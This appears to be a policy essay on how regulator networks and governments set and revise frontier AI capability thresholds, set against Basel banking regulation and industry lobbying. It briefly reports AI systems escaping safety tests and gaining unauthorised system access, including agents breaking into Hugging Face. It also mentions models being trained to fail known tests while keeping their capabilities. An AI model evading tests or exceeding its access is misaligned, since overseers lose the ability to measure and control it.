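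The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which may be its largest gap for thresholds. Two regulators could run the same test, get the same scores and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release. The French institute came closest to addressing this in a paper for the same meeting. It advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which results would change the next step, a question that a threshold answers in advance.

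The network published a list of agreed points 15 months after its founding and the guidance after 20 months. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it rose nearly fifteenfold over those 20 months. The Basel Committee has taken a median of 18 months to agree on revisions that impose substantial costs on banks.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the institutes, because the San Diego meeting in December 2025 was the one that focused on automated tests, and the guidance followed only about seven months later. The guidance also drew heavily on an American draft. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, noted that the February consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. Securities rules spread from the SEC in much the same way. Networks can agree on methods quickly this way if their strongest member has already done the work.

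### The Financial Stability Board and Mythos

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most financial regulators outside the United States had little access to the model, which might help people attack their banks. Within weeks, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began gathering what its members knew and planned to pass it on to the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who leads the FSB's work on monitoring risks, wanted everybody to be "working with the right information".

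In May Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, asked Anthropic to brief FSB members on what Mythos was finding, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. After a meeting of its full membership on 1 June, the FSB (2026) warned that such models might sharply increase cyber risks, and that hurried software fixes could make matters worse. Authorities from 24 jurisdictions had reached a common public view about two months after the model appeared. Much of what they knew must have come from Anthropic or the few organisations it had given access to, so the network spread information quickly but depended on the developer for it.

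The FSB also produced its written guidance fairly quickly. On 10 June it proposed twelve practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI, on matters such as the board's responsibilities, human oversight and reliance on outside suppliers. It allowed six weeks for comments and published the final version on 15 October. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, who chairs the committee responsible, said that members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe".

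But the networks had agreed on very little that could constrain anybody. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers a "menu" from which firms can choose. In announcing the proposal, the FSB (2026) said that it did not mean to create an international standard and had not designed the practices for the recent risks from frontier models, although some of them would help with those risks. The practices are for firms that use AI and set no expectations for the companies that develop it.

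Bailey's August letter to the G20 went further and asked governments to support safe release. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". FSB members agreed at their meeting on 16 and 17 November that advanced models had raised the risk to the financial system, and they discussed whether to update the FSB's earlier publications, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. AI will be one of the FSB's priorities in 2027, with a detailed plan due early that year.

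Even firm recommendations from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can take years to have an effect. The FSB issued recommendations on stablecoins in 2023, but its October 2025 review of members' progress found significant gaps and inconsistencies in their rules. If countries applied a common AI threshold as unevenly, developers would have a reason to release models from the most lenient country.

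### Whether anyone gave the networks the job

The FSB's handling of Mythos fits the view that regulator networks share information quickly. It is harder to test whether they are slow to agree on limits, because nobody had asked either the FSB or the AI institutes to set one for frontier models. The institutes' 20 months are therefore weak evidence of how fast they could revise a threshold if governments made them responsible for one.

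The governments that signed in Seoul did take on the task of setting thresholds, so they are the better test. They have missed their own deadline by almost two years. They also made the institutes responsible for testing methods but kept control of the thresholds, which seems significant. Verdier's theory predicts this division. If the theory is right, the networks lack a mandate largely because their members expect to disagree.

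Slaughter's supporters could answer that the institutes are young, and that a few more years of comparing test methods might build enough trust to agree on a numerical threshold. The Basel Committee's history supports this, since it took more than thirteen years to agree on its first capital standard, but AI developers are unlikely to give regulators that much time.

### The September 2026 statement

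On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. They cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they want developers to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

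According to Stanciuc, the signatories also want UN members to consider a new oversight body that would write standards, check compliance, and call governments together whenever AI passes a capability threshold they have agreed on. This would be much more formal than a network of regulators. A meeting of governments is an unusual consequence for crossing a threshold, and it might be a good time to revise the threshold too. The proposal assumes that states have agreed on thresholds and that somebody can tell promptly when a model crosses one. Anthropic has found it hard to tell this promptly even with its own models.

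The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. All but China had signed the Seoul statement in 2024, so the group willing to call for thresholds has lost several of its most important members. None of the eight frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed in 2025 came from a country that signed in September. The Commission's signature matters more than most because the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

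The United Kingdom's absence is odd. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's 2027 G20 presidency. The UK also coordinates the network of AI institutes, and the governor of its central bank chairs the FSB, so it is better placed than any other country to propose that one of these bodies maintain a common threshold. It would still have to persuade the United States, which has turned to its own classified threshold.

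## The United States' classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials at several American agencies 60 days to set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability and design a procedure for reviewing models that cross it. Although these officials work under one president and are not an international network, the order is the closest available test of how quickly regulators can set an AI threshold without a treaty, a legislative vote or a public consultation, and of what outsiders lose when they do.

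### Who sets the threshold

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the threshold to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which specialises in electronic intelligence) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). In consultation with White House advisers and the standards agency NIST, they are to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This is a capability threshold, and it covers only cyber capabilities.

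The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. This probably means both choosing the threshold and deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, though the wording is unclear. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that no civilian regulator has this power, and expected the process to run as a classified intelligence function without public rulemaking. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

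The order also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model before others. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. Thirty days leaves little time, since OpenAI needed 25 to reach its own finding on Astra.

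The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences to develop or release AI models, and it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no procedure for contesting a classification, although a developer that never volunteers may not need one.

### Export controls before there was a threshold

Officials were already dealing with developers one at a time. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Officials eased the controls for an undisclosed list of trusted partners and then lifted them on 30 June, according to Protect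 Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a nonprofit's request for government records.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to a model.

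The government's quickest interventions therefore did not depend on the new threshold. Officials judged each model separately, which let them act within days but gave other developers no rule to plan around. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

The export controls may also have encouraged companies to accept the voluntary framework, much like the penalty defaults that Sabel and Zeitlin describe. Think tanks on the left and the right went further and called the result licensing in all but name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary regime. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that companies could hardly refuse the government's requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The legal forum Just Security had expected courts to stop any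 compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. But the Commerce Department used export powers, which were separate from the order, so the order's promise not to create a licence offered little reassurance.

Unlike the targets of the European Commission's threats over electricity, Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress conceded that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. But it worried that outsiders cannot tell a security decision from retaliation when officials publish neither the standard nor the evidence.

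### What sixty days bought

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. That is very fast compared with the other regulators, and a normal Basel consultation would still have been open. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute rises by only about 30% in 60 days.

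Officials took about four months to respond with a framework after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. They might have responded a few days sooner without a postponement in late May. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order nearly identical to the one he later signed, then abruptly postponed it.

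But the official confirmed only that the framework was complete. The benchmark and the threshold had the same deadline, and since both are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies met it. Another part of the order seems to have been 12 days late. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws, was due within 30 days, but the White House and three departments launched it on 14 July.

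Much of the speed also comes from hierarchy. A president can give agencies a deadline and settle their disputes, whereas the Basel Committee's members all have to agree. The agencies were also writing a first threshold, so nobody had yet built a product or a law around it. The order requires them to maintain the benchmark but sets no date for reviewing it. If they revise the threshold as quickly as they set it, they will be faster than every regulator discussed so far, but the public will have no way of knowing.

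### What companies have said about the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources said some smaller companies also attended, although *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions.

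People briefed on that meeting described the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the model itself private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified benchmark may make these terms precise, since the order told the agencies to base the threshold on measured cyber capabilities. But a company without access to the benchmark would have to ask the government whether its model was covered, and would struggle to dispute the answer.

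During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. These controls could apply to models still in testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The model that was still unreleased when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might therefore not have reached the reviewers in time.

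Several officials from different parts of the administration will review each model, and no single agency is in charge. That may bring in more expertise, but it will make it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is the most consequential choice. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it the day after the briefing. The framework also explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Two models with the same hacking ability can therefore get different treatment because one developer publishes its model and the other sells access to it. This seems backwards for safety, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. However, a voluntary American review would probably not have covered the Chinese companies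 that publish many of the strongest open models, and the exemption spares their American competitors from review.

Nvidia, whose staff attended the briefing, had an interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models and had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing does not show that Huang changed the framework, and outsiders cannot check because the drafts are secret.

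### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little in public to justify the secrecy. The official who confirmed the deadline told Axios only that unclassified documents need not be "broadcast" to everyone. There are stronger arguments for secrecy, but they apply to some parts of the system much more than to others.

The reasons for classification are strongest for the tests. If developers know the exact tasks, they can train a model to fail them while it remains just as capable of attacking real systems. Tests built on unfixed software flaws would also be useful to attackers, and the choice of tests might reveal what the NSA itself can do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* noted that most discussion of AI governance had focused on transparency and public-facing standards, while this order focused on evaluating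 capabilities for national security. In such evaluations, an intelligence agency can use evidence that it could never give to a public standards committee.

A government benchmark also has value even if the public cannot see it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that such a benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, because the benchmark could measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers currently do most of this measuring themselves.

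The argument is weaker for the threshold. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical cyber capability, and an attacker learns nothing useful from it. Secrecy also does little to prevent gaming if officials share the threshold with developers, the only people who could game it.

The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, which covers procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how the government protects a company's trade secrets. Officials showed the framework to a group of competing companies. Some passages might deserve protection, including the security arrangements for storing models, but it is hard to see why the length of a review or a developer's right to respond would.

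### The objections

Researchers mainly object that they cannot check the government's work. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warned against relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. In June, officials told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

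In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI with banking, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is fair. Critics of the Basel Committee complain about who gets into its meetings, but anyone can read its standards and check whether a bank's published capital ratio meets them.

In September the same group and 27 others wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that sharing these only with the largest companies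 could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture.

Smaller developers could lose in two ways. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that some companies must plan products without knowing rules their larger rivals have read. The framework exempts open-source developers, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported a worry that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one for review. Others thought the exemption would help open-source developers catch up with the leaders, so its net effect on competition is uncertain.

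Conservatives have objected too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

### What members of Congress want instead

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Others want to replace it with legislation. On 23 July, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It appears to have grown out of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

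According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set duties by developer size. The duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Basing duties partly on company size is close to the approach Ball prefers.

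In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress.

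These proposals would give outsiders more control, but they are slower. Congress does not appear to have passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, more than four months after its introduction, whereas the agencies produced their framework in two months. But the next president can easily revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Developers deciding how to build a testing programme may reasonably prefer a slower rule that lasts.

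### Whether anyone has published, revised or used it since October

The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government released 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

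The government gave a fuller answer on 30 October. It had found another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. One withheld document is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government cited the exemption for classified information, among other grounds, although in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified part of it since then, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

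The agencies wrote the framework in 60 days and took 84 days to refuse the request to see it. That refusal was quick by the standards of the Freedom of Information Act. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to handle a simple request. The refusal still came too late for Congress, which had until 30 September to decide whether to renew legal protections that the government says GOLD EAGLE needs, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). A lawsuit can eventually force officials to disclose a rule, but if they revise it every few months, the disclosed version may no longer apply.

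There is some evidence that the agencies are using the framework. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies. Protect Democracy's complaint described new models as already going through the review. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of covered models or announced any revision. They could have changed the threshold several times since August, or not at all, so outsiders cannot measure its revision lag.

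Other governments are in much the same position as the public. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the European Union declined to comment. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, before officials had finished the framework. If the framework now restricts that kind of access, the international network of AI institutes could be unable to compare results on the most important models. Even if access continues, its members cannot align their own thresholds with an American one they are not allowed to see.

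## Whether industry shapes the rules of informal networks

Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that commented on the White House framework weakened it, because the drafts are secret. Banks' influence on the Basel Committee is much easier to study, since the Committee publishes its proposals and the responses to them. Researchers who have compared these documents agree that banks had remarkable access, but disagree about what they gained from it.

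### The banks that arrived first

*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) examines why Basel II missed its own aims. The Basel Committee had wanted to at least maintain the level of capital in the banking system and to treat banks more equally, but it let large banks calculate part of their requirements with their own risk models. The Committee's impact study found that banks using the most advanced version of this approach would need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks on the simpler approach would need 1.7% more.

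Lall used process tracing, which follows a decision through documents and interviews to see whether events happened in the order a theory predicts. The theory was that whoever reaches the negotiations first keeps an advantage, because regulators become reluctant to abandon early proposals after months of work on them. The largest banks arrived first because they knew the regulators personally. Their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), had a former Basel Committee chairman among its founders, and its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II. The IIF set up a group to advise on the new accord before negotiations began.

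The sequence of events fits the theory well. The IIF began asking for recognition of banks' own models in November 1997. Regulators were sceptical, and the 1999 draft gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every member had accepted the idea, and the second draft, in 2001, set out the approach in detail. Small banks learned of it from that draft. An official of an American community banking association said that by then it was "already set in stone". Developing countries also objected, but the Committee made only minor changes to the rules on banks' own models before adopting the accord in 2004.

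Large banks also won concessions on securitisations. The 1999 draft gave the top-rated slices a risk weight of 20%. The final accord lowered it to 7% for banks on the advanced approach and kept it at 20% for other banks.

Lall thinks early access matters only if nobody can effectively overturn the result later. Legislators who understood an agreement could reject it, but few understand capital rules. Lall explains Basel III the same way. Banks lost influence while G20 leaders set the agenda after Lehman's collapse, then regained some when the details went back to the Committee. In June 2010 the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the main rich economies by 3.1% by 2015. A study by the Committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years.

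Lall calls Basel III a failure, but that is debatable because the accord more than doubled the minimum for the best-quality capital. Lall compared the new level with what large banks had held before the crisis and with what Bank of England economists later thought best, which was at least twice as high.

### Access without consistent influence

Young (2012) studied Basel II in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, using archives and interviews with participants. Young agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that access did not always give them influence. When it did, the rules sometimes became stricter.

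Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Campaigns succeeded only when several conditions coincided, and that combination was fragile. Much depended on whether businesses were fighting one another.

Lall and Young differ partly because they chose different cases. Lall traced provisions on which the large banks got what they wanted, which helps explain how they won but gives little evidence of how often they win. Young included campaigns that failed. They also define capture differently. Lall borrows a definition from the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, in which industry gains "de facto control" of its regulators and uses it to enrich itself at society's expense. Young objects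 to treating influence as all or nothing.

Lall's and Young's findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Lall reports that the Committee softened its leverage ratio, a cap on a bank's total assets relative to its capital, when all the major banks opposed a strict version. That fits Young's emphasis on business unity. But large banks also prevailed over small banks in their conflict over internal models, which Lall's account of timing explains better.

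Later work on Basel III also found mixed results. Regulators made important concessions to banks but also adopted demanding new tools that banks strongly opposed. *When Does Finance Win?* (Commain, 2022) examined 29 issues to explain this pattern and found that successful lobbying required both strong collective action and circumstances that lobbyists could not control.

### Regulators and their national champions

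Neither Lall nor Young could see how each regulator voted. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) came closer by using regulators' positions that had leaked to the trade publication Risk.net. It compares them with the positions of banks in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan on 30 issues from Basel II and III.

A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks ("national champions") opposed it. The effect was stronger when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign rivals. Smaller banks' views made no difference. Because the Committee needs unanimity, these disagreements led it to weaken, delay or drop 11 of the 30 proposals.

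The researchers also analysed around 2,000 speeches by regulators. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, who ran banking supervision at Germany's central bank, called output floors "a reasonable approach". These floors limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. About a year later, he wanted Germany to prevent an output floor.

Haselmann and colleagues think regulators were probably serving the banks, though they cannot rule out other explanations. The pattern was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks. Regulators may instead have been protecting the public, since the failure of a country's biggest bank would hurt everyone there, but the pattern was just as strong where smaller banks together mattered more to the economy.

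This is the best direct evidence for Verdier's view that regulators defend their home industries. It also qualifies Lall's claim that Basel II served large banks wherever they were based. Regulators sometimes split because large banks in their countries want different things. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so regulators in an AI network could easily split in the same way.

### Letting banks estimate their own risk

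The 1988 Accord set the same capital requirement for a company loan whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt. This encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. Internal models were meant to fix this. Under Basel II, a bank could use its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, then enter that estimate into a formula that set the capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the model first.

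*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how honestly banks made these estimates, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models, but those banks made about half the loans.

Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so the adopters could not switch all their loans at once. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined its capital for some loans but not others. The researchers compared estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. These should have matched, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, enough to cut the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

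Companies also defaulted more often than the models predicted. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than their models estimated. The understatement was largest where banks had the most to gain from it, among the safest borrowers (for whom a small change in the estimate has a large effect on required capital) and at banks that were short of capital.

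Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated defaults most in new lending. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new system, and the researchers do not accuse them of fraud. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Banks had used the approved models for at least three years, so a good record before the reform did not guarantee accurate estimates afterwards.

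The study covers one country and acknowledges that other interpretations are possible. But the gap persisted every year until 2012, through a downturn and a recovery.

### When AI developers run the tests

AI developers are in a similar position when they test whether their own models have crossed a threshold. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release, and testers make many small choices that affect the result, such as how hard to push the model or which tasks to count. Those choices can favor the result the developer prefers even if nobody lies. The German evidence suggests that this bias would be greatest for models close to a threshold, where a small difference in the result matters most.

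AI differs from banking in several ways, some of which make understated risk harder to detect. Thousands of companies default or survive every year, so researchers could check banks' estimates against what happened. The disasters that AI thresholds are meant to prevent are rare, so a developer could understate the danger for years before anyone had comparable evidence. AI also has no equivalent of several banks assessing the same borrower, because each developer mostly tests its own models.

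In other respects AI should be easier to check, because a regulator with access to a model can rerun a test, whereas it cannot rerun a loan. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some companies' models, so researchers could compare a developer's results with an outsider's if both tested the same version.

AI companies also have different incentives from banks. A bank gains little by disclosing that its borrowers are riskier than they look, whereas an AI company may impress customers and investors with a very capable model. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Developers therefore do not always conclude that they are below a threshold, though both companies were applying rules they had written themselves. The temptation to reach that conclusion would probably be stronger if crossing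 a threshold meant that a regulator could block a release while rivals went ahead.

### Who shaped the EU's Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is the best-documented case of lobbying over AI thresholds and safeguards. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that thirteen independent experts led the work, with about 1,000 participants. The participants did not have equal access.

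Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, drew on insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their interpretation needs some caution, but the details are specific. Model developers could attend special workshops with the experts leading the drafting, and fifteen American companies made up nearly half the invitees. Other participants mostly had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones to ask, and sources said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

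Complaints about the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice fit the pattern Lall describes. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Google, by contrast, told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

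The Commission also hired consultants with ties to the industry. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies helped run the process, and insiders said they reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre had several large technology companies as paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest.

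Two changes between the second and third drafts matched what companies had asked for:

- **Discrimination.** Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked the drafters to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk. The third draft removed it from the list of risks that every developer must assess.
- **Copyright.** Developers would no longer have to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, only make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about them.

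The final Code still has a copyright chapter, which contains five measures according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Its safety chapter concentrates on four dangers, which do not include discrimination.

Because signing was voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening to stay out. Meta's chief lobbyist said before the final version that the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign". The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft then signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed,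 while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so the industry did not get everything it wanted.

### What would count as proof of capture

Lall points out in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that only a few people, most of them at the largest firms, know enough to help write international financial standards. Regulators therefore consult and recruit them. A workshop between regulators and AI developers could be a sensible way to gather evidence or the start of regulatory capture, and an outsider could not tell which by observing the meeting.

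Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a demanding test for capture in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that the rule moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry deliberately pursued the change and plausibly caused a good part of it. Commain's test of influence is similar but leaves out the public interest, so it can identify successful lobbying without showing that the public lost.

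Four of the cases so far do unevenly on Carpenter and Moss's test.

| Case | What the public interest required | Movement away from it | Evidence that industry caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal models in Basel II | Keeping overall capital at least level, by the Committee's own account | Large, on the Committee's own estimates | Strong, since the IIF asked first and then worked with the drafters |
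| Basel III's minimum capital | Disputed | None from the old rule, which became stricter | The IIF overstated the costs, with unclear effect |
| American limit on exported computers, 2002 | Assessing military uses, as the law required | Large, with little assessment | Strong, since an industry letter started the revision |
| Discrimination in the EU Code | Protecting fundamental rights, which the AI Act counts among systemic risks | Moved from mandatory to optional | Identical requests from two companies, but a legal argument pointed the same way |

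The case of internal models comes closest to proving that industry shaped the rules. The EU case is harder to judge because the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models. The drafters may have decided in good faith that discrimination did not qualify, since much weaker models can discriminate too. A record of their reasons would help settle the question.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, and weak capture, which only reduces the rule's benefits. Basel II looks like weak capture, because banks still had to hold some capital. Even an AI risk threshold that companies have softened may therefore be worth having.

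One practical way to tell expertise from capture is to check whether the industry's claims are accurate. The IIF's estimate of lost output was about eight times the regulators' own. The computer makers said that large servers would soon be common, but auditors found only one company making them. In both cases a public body could check the claim itself. An AI regulator that could not test models would have to rely on developers' claims, and outsiders could not tell whether it had been informed or misled.

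### Whether frequent revision helps industry

Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and they have the money to take part every time. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Civil society groups working on the Code often had one or two people following the whole process. If a network revised its thresholds every four months, these groups would probably miss some of the early discussions, which Lall considers the most important.

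But Lall's theory also gives a reason to expect that frequent revision would make industry's wins easier to undo. Early proposals stick because regulators have put so much work into them and companies have built systems to comply. The Basel II draft that set out the internal models approach ran to 139 pages. Changing the number in a compute threshold takes very little work, so regulators could reverse a bad change at the next meeting.

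That argument applies much less to the choice of who measures than to the number itself. The Committee accepted internal models in 2000. After the financial crisis had discredited those models, it revised its rules in 2009 and 2010 but kept the models both times. In July 2009 the IIF had urged regulators to make any changes within the existing framework. Only the December 2017 agreement substantially limited how much capital banks could save by using the models. Developers' control over their own tests could last just as long, even if a network often revised the thresholds.

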